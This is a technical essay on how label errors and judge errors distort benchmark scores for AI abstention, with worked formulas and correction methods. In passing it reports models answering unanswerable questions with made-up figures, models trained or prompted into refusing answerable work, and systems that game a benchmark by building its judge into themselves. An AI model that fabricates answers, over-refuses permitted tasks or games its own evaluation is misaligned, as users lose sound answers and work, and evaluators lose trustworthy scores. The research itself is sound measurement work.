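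Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no human labels. They show a model a claim and its opposite separately, and if it accepts both, at least one verdict must be wrong. Researchers could adapt this by asking a rater, in separate runs, whether a context is sufficient and whether anything necessary is missing. If the rater answered yes to both, at least one answer would be wrong. But the check would miss a gap that the rater confidently overlooks, because the rater would answer yes and then no, just as it would for a sufficient context.

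Negative controls like Kochergin and Konovalov's catch labellers that accept almost any document on the same broad subject, but miss those that wrongly accept documents only when they are about the question itself. A harder control would remove the crucial fact from a sufficient context and check whether the verdict changes. Someone would need to confirm that the fact was necessary to answer the question.

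Only a comparison with people can reveal gaps that every model misses. Human annotators should judge a random sample without seeing the models' verdicts, and the sample has to include contexts labelled sufficient. In the main part of their audit, Hu and colleagues sent all 22 verdicts of partial or missing support to a second agent, which upheld them. They checked the verdicts of full support only automatically, to confirm that the quoted passages existed, although a gap that every model missed would lead to a verdict of full support. The annotators also have to understand the material. One of Hu's coauthors tried to rate answers without seeing the models' identities or the judges' verdicts, but later reported having trouble understanding the material and skipping items, so the ratings couldn't validate anything.

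### The dispute over relevance assessors

Researchers in information retrieval have already debated whether models can replace human annotators. In 2024, Upadhyay and colleagues compared human relevance judgements with those of UMBRELA, a tool based on a language model, in an evaluation of 75 search systems. The queries were new, so the model couldn't have memorised earlier judgements of them. The systems ranked similarly under both sets of judgements, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89. (Tau is the share of pairs of systems ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders.) Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's judgements could replace fully manual ones, and that having people help the tool brought no clear benefit.

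Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, confirmed the high overall correlation but objected that much of it came from telling good systems from bad ones. Among the best 20 systems, tau was only 0.51, so the rankings based on model and human judgments disagreed on about one pair in four. Researchers trying to show an improvement over the best existing systems need those comparisons to be right. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because the human judgments covered only 27 queries.

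Their other objection is that developers can build the judge into the system it judges. A team that included Clarke did this deliberately, using GPT-4o's relevance judgements to order its results. Its entry ranked 5th on UMBRELA's labels and 28th on human labels. Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every system reordered its results using UMBRELA's labels. The results improved on the human labels too, so UMBRELA's labels contain useful information. But tau for the best five systems fell to −0.40, and twelve systems scored above 0.95 on UMBRELA's labels and only 0.68 to 0.72 on the human ones.

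Clarke and Dietz also argue that only people can provide a gold standard, because search systems exist to serve human needs. This is less persuasive for answerability, since whether a price follows from a set of equations doesn't depend on anyone's needs. But their objection to building the judge into the system it evaluates applies fully. A system that runs a benchmark's sufficiency rater on each context and abstains whenever it returns "insufficient" will have a recall of 100%, however often the rater is wrong. Joren and colleagues used a sufficiency rater to help decide when models should abstain, but they avoided this problem by measuring how many of the remaining answers were correct.

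### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Statistical tests can help decide when a model is good enough to replace a human annotator. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend having at least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test sets aside one person at a time and compares how well that person and the model match the others. The model passes if it does significantly better than at least half of the people, after a small allowance for being cheaper. At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets tested.

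*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to datasets in which different people label different items. The test repeatedly replaces one human label per item with the model's and checks whether agreement falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%, so if agreement among the human labels is 0.60, agreement with the model included must stay above 0.56. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of the combinations tested, or 47% when each model used its best prompt.

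Neither test detects errors that the model shares with the annotators, and a model can also pass when its errors are the kind that the circularity argument predicts. Suppose each person mislabels 15% of items at random, while the model mislabels 8%, all of them items whose contexts have gaps that the tested models also overlook. Replacing a person with the model raises agreement, so the model passes easily, even though all of its errors inflate the tested models' scores.

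Researchers can check whether the labeller and the tested model miss the same gaps by comparing the labeller's errors with the model's behaviour on a sample that people have judged blind. Suppose people judge 100 contexts insufficient, and the tested model abstains on 60 and answers on 40. If the labeller wrongly marks as sufficient 3 of the 60 (5%) and 12 of the 40 (30%), the two models are missing many of the same gaps. Measured against the labeller's verdicts, the tested model's recall (the share of insufficient contexts on which it abstains) would be 57/85, or 67%, instead of the true 60%.

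## Whether noisy labels can separate good judgement from decisiveness

Some labels will be wrong, whether people or language models produce them. A score based on these labels can still be useful if the errors don't change which of two models scores higher. Whether they do depends on the trait the score is meant to measure.

### Judgement and decisiveness

Here, a model's judgement is how differently it treats answerable and unanswerable items, and its decisiveness is its readiness to answer items of either kind. Let s be the share of truly unanswerable items on which the model abstains, and f the corresponding share for truly answerable items. The simplest measure of judgement is s − f, which is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that abstains equally often on both kinds.

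In an invented example, a discerning model abstains on 90% of unanswerable items and 5% of answerable ones, so the difference between the two rates, s − f, is 0.85. An indiscriminate model abstains on 92% and 60%, so its s − f is only 0.32, even though it abstains on slightly more unanswerable items.

Psychologists have a standard way to separate the two traits, signal detection theory. It assumes that each item gives the model some amount of evidence that information is missing, and that the model abstains when this evidence passes a threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the usual formulas, which for abstention become:

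d′ = z(s) − z(f)

c = −½ (z(s) + z(f))

The function z converts a proportion into the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The sensitivity d′ measures judgement, and the criterion c measures decisiveness. A positive c means that the model needs more evidence before it abstains. The discerning model has a d′ of 2.93 and a c of 0.18, and the indiscriminate model has a d′ of 1.15 and a c of −0.83.

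A single accuracy figure can obscure the difference between good judgement and decisiveness. Dong and colleagues compared two small models on When2Call, which tests whether a model uses a software tool only when it should. Averaged over examples that need the tool and examples that don't, accuracy was 0.65 for gemma-2-9b and 0.64 for Phi-3.5-mini. But gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool even when it was needed, while Phi-3.5-mini used it on most examples, including many where it wasn't needed, so the two models need opposite corrections.

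*AgentAbstain* applies the same analysis to its 17 agents. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 have almost the same d′ (1.78 and 1.73), but GPT-5.5 is much more inclined to act, with a c of 0.47 compared with 0.01 for Opus. Correct abstention fell from 52.5% in DeepSeek V3.2 to 43.0% in V4 Pro because the newer model was more inclined to act (c rose from 0.49 to 0.76). It told the tasks apart about as well as the older one (d′ went from 1.27 to 1.32).

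Training can change a model's decisiveness without improving its judgement much. Thakur and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained to abstain when its documents lacked the answer. The training raised correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the trained model attempted only 43.6% of answerable questions. The answerable questions it declined were only slightly harder than average. Other models answered 65.7% of them correctly, compared with 68.5% of all answerable questions.

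Prompts sometimes improve a model's judgement and sometimes change only its decisiveness. When the AgentAbstain team added a strict instruction to refuse or ask if anything was unclear, Opus 4.7 abstained correctly more often (92.9%, up from 79.0%) but carried out far fewer of the tasks it should have (56.4%, down from 76.1%), and its d′ stayed flat. The same instruction raised Gemini 3 Flash's d′ from 1.49 to 1.90, perhaps because it listed the kinds of problem to look for. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that prompts mainly shift decisiveness in a related task, refusing unsafe requests.

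### Recall with random label errors

Let ρ be the share of "unanswerable" labels that are right (the label precision), and σ the share of "answerable" labels that are right. Suppose for now that the errors are unrelated to the model's behaviour, so that it treats a mislabelled item like any other item of the same true kind. Of the items labelled unanswerable, a share ρ really are, and the model abstains on s of those. The other 1 − ρ are answerable, and it abstains on f of them:

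observed recall = ρs + (1 − ρ)f

A perfect model, with s = 1 and f = 0, therefore scores only ρ. A model can score higher only by abstaining on items that have an answer.

Suppose ρ is 0.675. (MediQ's "unanswerable" labels would have this precision if 32.5% of them were wrong, the same share as the audit flagged among all MediQ items.) The two invented models then score as follows:

| | Discerning model | Indiscriminate model | Gap |
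|---|---|---|---|
| True recall (s) | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| True false abstention rate (f) | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Observed recall | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.19 |

The last gap is 0.19 before rounding, and nearly all of it comes from the mislabelled items, which contribute 0.325 × 0.55, or 0.18. Wrong labels can also reverse the models' ranking by recall. If the discerning model abstained on 95% of the unanswerable items, its true recall would be higher than the indiscriminate model's, but its observed recall would be lower, at only 0.66.

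### Subtracting false abstentions

The observed false abstention rate has a similar formula. A share 1 − σ of the items labelled answerable are really unanswerable, so the rate is (1 − σ)s + σf. Subtracting it from observed recall gives:

ρs + (1 − ρ)f − (1 − σ)s − σf = (ρ + σ − 1)(s − f)

The factor ρ + σ − 1 depends only on the labels, so when it is positive, it shrinks every model's s − f in the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. If σ is 0.95, the factor is 0.625. The discerning model's 0.85 becomes 0.53 and the indiscriminate model's 0.32 becomes 0.20, so the discerning model is still clearly ahead. However, a benchmark needs roughly two and a half times as many items to detect the smaller gap.

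Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove an equivalent result for balanced error, the average of a classifier's error rates on the two kinds of item. They also prove that no other weighting of these two rates has such a simple relation to its true value whatever the labels' error rates are. Recall puts all the weight on one kind of item, so it lacks this relation.

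Li, Zhou and colleagues argued in their audit of AbstentionBench that label noise makes methods look more alike than they are. The formula supports this for s − f but not for recall. In the invented example, noise widened the gap in recall from 0.02 to 0.19.

The difference s − f doesn't measure judgement alone. In AgentAbstain, Gemini 3 Flash has a slightly higher d′ than GPT-5 (1.49 against 1.39), but the published figures imply that its s − f is lower (about 0.40 against 0.51). This is because Gemini's criterion is so far towards acting that it attempts many tasks it should decline.

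Using d′ avoids that problem but loses the protection against wrong labels. Suppose a cautious answerer has s = 0.90 and f = 0.20, and a bold answerer has s = 0.50 and f = 0.01. The bold answerer has the higher d′, 2.33 to 2.12. If every "unanswerable" label is right but one in ten "answerable" labels is wrong, the order reverses, with an observed d′ of 1.56 for the bold answerer and 1.89 for the cautious one. The bold answerer led because its false abstention rate was very low, and a few wrong labels are enough to make a rate that low look much higher.

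Label errors also distort how decisive a model appears. With ρ = 0.675 and σ = 0.95, the discerning model's average abstention rate over the two kinds of item appears to be 36% when it is really 47.5%, so the model seems readier to answer than it is.

### The area under the ROC curve

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) avoids both problems, but it requires a graded response, such as a model's rating of how likely each item is to lack necessary information. The AUC is the probability that a random unanswerable item gets a higher rating than a random answerable one, with ties counting as half, so guessing again gives 0.5. Only the order of the ratings counts, so the model's threshold for abstaining doesn't affect the result. Researchers use the same measure, under the name AUROC, to compare detectors of insufficient contexts.

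With random label errors, there are four possibilities when someone draws one item labelled unanswerable and one labelled answerable:

| Labels | Probability | Chance that the item labelled unanswerable gets the higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | ρσ | AUC |
| Both wrong | (1 − ρ)(1 − σ) | 1 − AUC |
| Both items really unanswerable | ρ(1 − σ) | ½ |
| Both items really answerable | (1 − ρ)σ | ½ |

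Multiplying each probability by its chance and adding the results gives the formula that Menon and colleagues derived in 2015, which can be written as:

observed AUC − ½ = (ρ + σ − 1)(AUC − ½)

Noisy labels shrink AUC's distance from 0.5 by the same factor as before. With the labels in the example, a true AUC of 0.90 appears as 0.75 and one of 0.80 as 0.69, so the better model still scores higher. Most abstention benchmarks can't use AUC because it needs a rating for each question and they record only whether the model abstained. The ratings may also not match what the model does when someone simply asks it the question.

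### Errors that depend on the model

All of these results assume that a model treats mislabelled items like other items of the same true kind. A badly edited item often breaks this assumption, because the answer may still be there but hard to find. The benchmark then gives credit to a weak model that misses the answer and abstains, but counts a more capable model's correct answer as overconfidence.

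Suppose 20% of the "unanswerable" labels are wrong, and two models each abstain on 70% of the items that really are unanswerable. On the mislabelled items, the weaker model abstains 60% of the time and the stronger one 10%. Their observed recall is:

- Weaker model: 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.68
- Stronger model: 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.58

The stronger model looks ten points worse only because it answered questions that had answers. Subtracting false abstentions wouldn't help if both models abstain equally often on the ordinary answerable items.

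Evidence from other benchmarks is mixed. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) tests whether models can predict how a program's running time grows with its input. Corrupting about 15% of the labels changed the order of very few pairs of models, because all the models were scored against the same wrong labels, which lowered their scores together. But using the same wrong labels for every model isn't enough to keep abstention scores in order. The discerning and indiscriminate models were also scored against the same labels, and recall still exaggerated the gap between them because they responded differently to the mislabelled items.

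*RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels of POPE, a set of yes/no questions about objects in images. Rankings by recall and by precision stayed roughly the same, and both followed how often each model said yes. But some of the models with the best F1 scores, such as InternVL2.5-8B, fell to the bottom of the F1 ranking. Because recall largely reflected how readily a model said yes, its stable rankings did not show that the errors in the original labels were harmless.

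Researchers can look for label errors that count against stronger models. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, estimated the overall ability of 114 models, then flagged items on which stronger models were less likely to match the answer key. For the 200 items that showed this pattern most strongly, GPT-5.4 weighed the verdicts of several strong models and judged 95% of the labels wrong.

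The method would be harder to interpret on an abstention benchmark. If more capable models answer an "unanswerable" item more often, they may be finding an answer that the edit failed to remove, or they may be more overconfident. The pattern of answering and abstaining would be the same in either case. As with the flagged MediQ items, comparing the models' answers is more informative, because guesses should vary more than answers found in the context.

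### Does reasoning training harm abstention?

Kirichenko and colleagues claim that reasoning training makes models worse at abstaining, based mainly on recall, which fell by an average of 24 points in their two matched pairs of models. Reasoning models are better at solving problems, so label errors that depend on ability are an obvious alternative explanation for the drop.

However, wrong labels are unlikely to explain the whole fall in recall, because they affect it only through the mislabelled items. Even if Llama 3.3 70B abstained on every mislabelled item and DeepSeek R1 Distill on none, 20% of the "unanswerable" labels would have to be wrong to produce the 20-point drop between them. If the two abstained on 60% and 10% of those items, as in the invented example, 40% of the labels would have to be wrong. Some transcripts also show real overconfidence, such as s1.1 making up a figure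 for the number of bolts in the Golden Gate Bridge.

Kirichenko and colleagues also cut off s1.1's reasoning at lengths from 512 to 4,096 tokens (each roughly a word or less). More reasoning improved accuracy on answerable questions, but recall didn't improve on GSM8K-Abstain and got worse on UMWP, whose edited school problems include some debatable labels. This pattern could arise because longer reasoning recovers answers from badly edited problems, or because it leads the model to answer problems that can't be answered.

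Even if the fall in recall is real, it may reflect greater decisiveness rather than worse judgement. Suppose an ordinary model has recall s = 0.66 and a false abstention rate f = 0.03, and its reasoning version has s = 0.46 and f = 0.01. Their d′ values are almost the same, 2.29 and 2.23, so under signal detection theory nearly all of the 20-point drop would come from a change of threshold. Distinguishing a false abstention rate of 3% from one of 1% requires very accurate labels. If just 2% of the "answerable" labels were wrong, the observed rates would rise to about 4% and 2%. Kirichenko and colleagues report high precision in both models, but that doesn't show whether judgement or the threshold changed.

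Several findings suggest that reasoning models notice missing information and answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in the models' working than in their final answers. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that reasoning models identified what was missing within about the first quarter of their working, and then carried on.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also have some of the data needed to answer this question. Half of their items came from QuestBench, which pairs each unanswerable school problem with its answerable original. But they scored the answerable items by whether the answer was correct, not by whether the model abstained. Training that makes a model better at arithmetic would widen the gap they found between answering and abstaining, without changing how often it abstains. Counting abstentions on the answerable items would remove the problem.

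The three explanations make different predictions about how a reasoning model should compare with the ordinary version:

| Explanation | Abstention on items proved unanswerable | Abstention on their answerable versions | Answers to badly edited items |
|---|---|---|---|
| It finds answers that the edit left behind | About the same | The same or lower | Mostly right and supported by the context |
| It is more decisive | Lower | Lower | More frequent, whether right or wrong |
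| Its judgement is worse | Lower | The same or higher | More frequent and often unsupported |

More than one explanation may be true. To separate them, researchers need both versions' responses to the first two kinds of item, from many matched pairs of models. For the badly edited items, people who don't know which model gave each answer should check whether it follows from the context. Ratings from both versions would also help, because the AUC should fall if judgement got worse but stay the same if only the threshold moved.

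### The sceptical argument

A sceptic could accept all this and still doubt that abstention scores reveal much about judgement:

1. Abstention scores depend on answerability labels.
2. Label errors gather on borderline items.
3. Good judgement shows mainly on borderline items, because any competent model can handle the clear ones.
4. So abstention scores can't separate good judgement from decisiveness.

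The scores depend on the labels, but they can still rank models correctly, as s − f and the AUC do when the label errors are random. The sceptic therefore needs the claim about borderline items to show that the errors aren't random.

That claim is plausible when labels come from human judgement. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) call it reasonable to expect more noise on intrinsically harder items. They show that the protection for balanced error then fails, because the classifier that looks best on the noisy labels may not be the best one. For a broad class of such noise, the ranking of items that maximises AUC is the same on noisy labels as on clean ones. That result applies to a perfect model and doesn't guarantee that two imperfect models keep their order when the labels are noisy.

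Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, offers a parallel from image recognition. People have relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard test set, so researchers know which original labels are wrong. Overall, 11.1% of the labels are wrong. Guo tested 103 classifiers, and of the images that a group of 66 of them all got "wrong", 61% were mislabelled. A benchmark builder who keeps only the items that every model fails will therefore collect mislabelled ones.

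This supports the sceptic less than it seems to. A wrong label makes a correct answer count as a failure, so label errors would be more common among the failures even if the images were easy. Some known errors in abstention benchmarks are also in clear-cut items. The MediQ question about removing a breast has an obvious answer, and the SQuAD 2.0 paragraph still states the number of networks. Careless editing can spoil any item, and a second reader can often spot the fault at once.

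A benchmark can have many wrong labels and still rank models in nearly the same order. Guo found that 32% of the ImageNet images in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark built from classifiers' failures, had no correct label. Rescoring models against the objects people had found in those images moved none of the top ten by more than two places. This too is only a parallel, since an image classifier can't gain credit by abstaining.

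### Clear items

Models often fail on clear items, so judgement does not show mainly on borderline ones, and clear items are enough to reveal gross overclaiming. o3-mini answered 42% of TreeCut's smallest unanswerable puzzles, whose labels follow from their equations. In AgentAbstain, three annotators each judged between 94% and 98% of a sample of task pairs to be well designed, but the best agent got both halves right in only 59.5% of pairs. A perfect agent would score well over 90% even if it failed every badly designed pair.

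Noisy labels are less useful for comparing the best models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 are only 0.1 points apart in AgentAbstain, a gap much smaller than the share of doubtful pairs. On 16 of the 263 pairs, nearly every model did the task it should have done, but at most one model declined the version it should have declined. Those pairs may be the hardest in the benchmark, or their labels may be wrong. Guo's result is a good reason to check them first.

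The sceptic's position will also get stronger as models improve. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) revised the questions and labels of several older benchmarks, and the number of model errors often fell by more than half. About 75% of the errors on SVAMP, a set of school mathematics problems, were on badly written or mislabelled questions. Once models get nearly all the clear questions right, most of the remaining differences between them will be on flawed ones.

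If the gap between two models' observed recall is larger than 1 − ρ, the share of "unanswerable" labels that are wrong, the higher-scoring model must also abstain more often on the correctly labelled items, whatever pattern the errors follow. With 5% of these labels wrong, label errors alone could explain a 3-point gap but not a 20-point one.

### Paired items

Pairs that differ in one fact also help with borderline items, because annotators only have to agree on which version better supports an answer. They may disagree about whether the dog's only recorded weight, which is eight months old, is enough to work out her dose. But if someone deletes that weight and nothing else in the record indicates it, they should all agree that the edited record supports an answer less well than the original. A model that answers from the edited record but abstains on the original is therefore wrong, however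 much evidence an answer requires.

A model can respond to both records in the same way without making a mistake. A strict vet, for example, would decline to work out a dose from either. Over many pairs, though, a model with good judgement should abstain more often when the deciding fact is missing, wherever it sets its threshold for answering.

Scoring by pairs also removes the reward for indiscriminate abstention. In AgentAbstain, a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that abstains at random with probability p gets both versions right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. If an edit fails and both versions are answerable, a perfect model loses the pair. A model that always abstains also gets no credit for the pair, whereas recall would have given it full credit for the mislabelled version.

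Dong and colleagues built their test, FLIPACT, on this principle. One pair of questions, for example, is whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room and whether to use one in a dangerously wet room. Both questions need the same knowledge about humidifiers, so a model has to take account of the room to get both right. A rule derives the answers from each tool's properties, which language models had annotated. When Dong and colleagues altered the annotations until a quarter of the answers changed, the rankings of 44 models by sensitivity and by criterion stayed intact, although the errors made the models look readier to act. These artificial errors were unrelated to what was difficult for any model, so the result doesn't cover label errors that only capable models can detect.

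## Correcting abstention scores for wrong labels

Researchers who know how often a benchmark's labels are wrong can invert the formulas for the effect of label noise to estimate what a model would have scored with correct labels. To estimate the error rates, they draw a random sample of items with each label and have annotators carefully decide whether each question is answerable, without seeing the original labels or any model's responses. The share of "unanswerable" labels that the annotators confirm is an estimate of ρ, and the share of "answerable" labels they confirm is an estimate of σ.

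### Solving for the true rates

Call the observed recall R and the observed false abstention rate F. Both are mixtures of the model's true rates, s and f, provided that it treats mislabelled items like other items of the same true kind. Solving for the true rates gives:

s = (σR − (1 − ρ)F) / (ρ + σ − 1)

f = (ρF − (1 − σ)R) / (ρ + σ − 1)

Suppose ρ is 0.80, σ is 0.95, and a model has an observed recall of 0.60 and an observed false abstention rate of 0.10. Then the corrected recall s is (0.57 − 0.02)/0.75, or 0.73, and the corrected false abstention rate f is (0.08 − 0.03)/0.75, or 0.07. The corrected recall is 13 points higher than the observed value because one in five of the items labelled unanswerable had an answer, and the model usually answered those items.

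The adjudicated items have to come from the same benchmark, since ρ and σ depend on its mix of items.

### What 100 adjudicated items can establish

If the estimate of ρ comes from 100 items, 80 of which the annotators upheld, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.71 to 0.87. The corrected rates change accordingly:

| ρ | Corrected recall | Corrected false abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
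| 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.07 |

The other estimates are uncertain too. With 500 items under each label, and 100 of each adjudicated, the 95% interval for corrected recall is roughly 65% to 82%. The interval for uncorrected recall is narrower, at 56% to 64%, but it excludes the best estimate of 73%.

The corrected false abstention rate, f, depends mainly on σ. If the annotators upheld 95 of 100 "answerable" labels, σ could be anywhere from 0.89 to 0.98, and f from 2% to 9%. A team that cares mostly about recall should therefore adjudicate mostly "unanswerable" labels.

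The intervals widen sharply as ρ + σ approaches 1, because both formulas divide by ρ + σ − 1. In the example, a 3-point error in R − F becomes a 4-point error in s − f. For the strongest retriever that Kochergin and Konovalov tested, ρ is about 0.10 and σ about 0.96 by phi-4's judgements, so the divisor is 0.06 and the same error becomes 50 points. When ρ + σ is exactly 1, unanswerable items are equally common under both labels. Every model's expected R then equals its expected F, however good its judgement, so s and f cannot be recovered from them.

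The formulas can also give impossible results. If the model's observed false abstention rate had been 2%, f would have been −2%. With σ at 0.95, one in twenty items labelled answerable has no answer, so a model with a recall of about 75% should abstain on nearly 4% of the group because of these mislabelled items alone. A negative result could be due to chance, but it could also mean that the model abstains less often on mislabelled items than on other unanswerable ones.

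### From screening tests to model judges

Epidemiologists have long corrected for imperfect tests. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a method for estimating how common a disease is from a screening test that makes mistakes. If the test detects a share q₁ of sick people, clears a share q₀ of healthy ones, and is positive for a share p of everyone, the true share of sick people is:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

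For example, suppose a test detects 90% of cases and clears 95% of healthy people. If 22% of a town tests positive, about 20% of the town is ill.

Correcting abstention scores for wrong labels is like evaluating a new medical test against an imperfect older one, with the model as the new test and the label as the old. In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) reanalysed a cell test for precancerous lesions that researchers had compared with biopsy. The cell test appeared to detect 65% of cases. But biopsy detects only 74% of cases and correctly clears 91% of healthy patients, and correcting for these errors raised the cell test's figure to 89%. In simulations, the correction was accurate only when the two tests' mistakes were unrelated. For very rare conditions, some simulated estimates of sensitivity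 (the share of cases detected) averaged more than four trillion, although sensitivity cannot exceed 1.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply Rogan and Gladen's formula to language models that mark other models' answers. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones flatters models whose true accuracy is below 75% and penalises those above it. The correction needs a calibration sample, a set of answers that people have marked as well. If the judge marks n answers, and people find m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect answers in the calibration sample, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately:

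[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Having the judge mark more answers shrinks only the first term. The other two shrink only if people mark more.

The correction removes bias but doesn't necessarily reduce the number of human labels needed. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses, Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges gave a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used alone. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested 56 pairings of a judge with a model on text questions and found that the judge could reduce the human labels needed in only six. On questions with images, the judge could not reduce them in any pairing. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it would have required about four times as many human labels as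 marking a random sample by hand.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the human-labelled sample differently. It starts with the judge's figure for all the responses and adds the average difference between the human and judge verdicts on the sample:

estimate = judge's rate on all responses + (human rate − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose a judge counts 60% of 1,000 responses as abstentions. People read a random 100 of them and find 52 abstentions, while the judge found 58 in the same 100. The corrected estimate is 60 + 52 − 58, or 54%. If the sample is random, this method is unbiased whatever the judge's error rates are, so nobody has to estimate them. A refinement called PPI++ starts with the human rate and adds a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's rates on the full set and on the sample, which here gives 52 + λ(60 − 58). If the judge is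 poor, the best λ is close to 0 and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan and Gladen's formula unless the judge is perfect. With human labels for 10% of a set of Chatbot Arena votes, PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference, gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide on average, while Rogan and Gladen's formula gave almost useless intervals of 76 to 96 points.

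Lee and colleagues point out that the older formula still works when the calibration sample and the test have different shares of correct answers, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased in that case. This difference matters when a team reuses an old calibration sample. For a fixed benchmark, researchers can draw the sample at random from its items, so prediction-powered inference is usually the better choice.

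Using a judge's scores saves little human labour if the judge is weak. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), judges' scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in workers' ratings. Using them could reduce the standard error by at most about 4%, and typically didn't reduce it at all. Savings were similarly small with the older automatic measures in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018), which cut the cost of human evaluation by only 7 to 13%.

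### One calibration sample for several models

Marking a separate calibration sample for every model is expensive, so it is tempting to estimate a judge's error rates once and reuse them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this can reverse a comparison. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large, acting as judge, was much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (q₀ + q₁ − 1 was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen). The methods gave these estimates of Gemma's lead:

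| Method | Estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with a shared sample increased the error, and even PPI++ overstated the lead. Fiedler recommends reporting q₀ + q₁ − 1 for each model, with an interval for the difference between models. However, a small difference doesn't guarantee that a shared correction will be accurate. On mathematics questions, the interval included zero, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind although the two models were practically level.

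Answerability labels avoid part of this problem. If every model gets the same context, whether an item is answerable doesn't depend on the model, so one adjudicated sample can serve them all. But models can still respond differently to the mislabelled items. Checking how each model responded to the adjudicated items solves this and requires no further adjudication.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, half with each label, and annotators adjudicate 100 of each. As before, the observed recall is 60% and the false abstention rate 10%. The annotators find that 80 of the "unanswerable" items and 5 of the "answerable" ones are really unanswerable. The model abstained on 48 of the 80 and 3 of the 5, so its true recall is 51/85, or 60%. The correction formula gave 73% because it assumed the model would abstain on only 7% of the 20 mislabelled "unanswerable" items, when in fact it abstained on 12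 of them. (The sample here matches the whole benchmark exactly. If it didn't, prediction-powered inference could adjust the two counts, 51 and 85, before dividing.)

### When the judge misreads responses

So far we have treated R and F as correct counts of a model's abstentions. In practice a judge does the counting, and it can make mistakes. When Kirichenko and colleagues tested AbstentionBench's judge on 150 responses, it was right on 88% of them. Their figures imply that it recognised about 49 of 59 abstentions (83%) and wrongly counted about 8 of 91 answers as abstentions (9%).

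If a judge recognises a share a of abstentions and miscounts a share b of answers as abstentions, a true abstention rate x appears as b + (a − b)x. To correct for both judge and label errors, researchers first calculate (observed rate − b)/(a − b) for R and F, which corrects for the judge's errors, then put the results into the label formulas. Together, the two kinds of error multiply the difference s − f by (a − b)(ρ + σ − 1), which is 0.74 × 0.75, or about 0.56, with the figures above.

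The table applies this to the original example.

| Correction | Recall | False abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Labels only | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Labels and judge, same judge error rates for both labels | 0.87 | −0.03 |
| Labels and judge, different judge error rates for each label | 0.77 | 0.03 |

The third row is impossible, so at least one of its assumptions must be wrong. The judge's error rates are probably not the same for both labels, as the row assumes. The judge's prompt includes the answerability label, which may make the judge more likely to report an abstention when the item is labelled unanswerable. The last row uses invented rates that differ by label: 88% and 14% for items labelled unanswerable, and 75% and 5% for the others. Li and Gu used the same prompt in November 2026. Removing the label from the prompt would be a simple improvement, but researchers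 should still measure the judge's errors separately for each label.

The published error rates may not carry over to other models either. The annotated responses came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are not reasoning models, and Kirichenko and colleagues chose the responses partly by how an earlier version of the judge had labeled them.

Only a comparison with human readings can reveal the error rates a and b. Rerunning a judge can't, because it may repeat the same mistake each time. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a judge gave the same verdict all eight times on 91.1% of 774 runs, but that consistency doesn't show that the verdicts were correct.

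### Correcting an overclaiming rate

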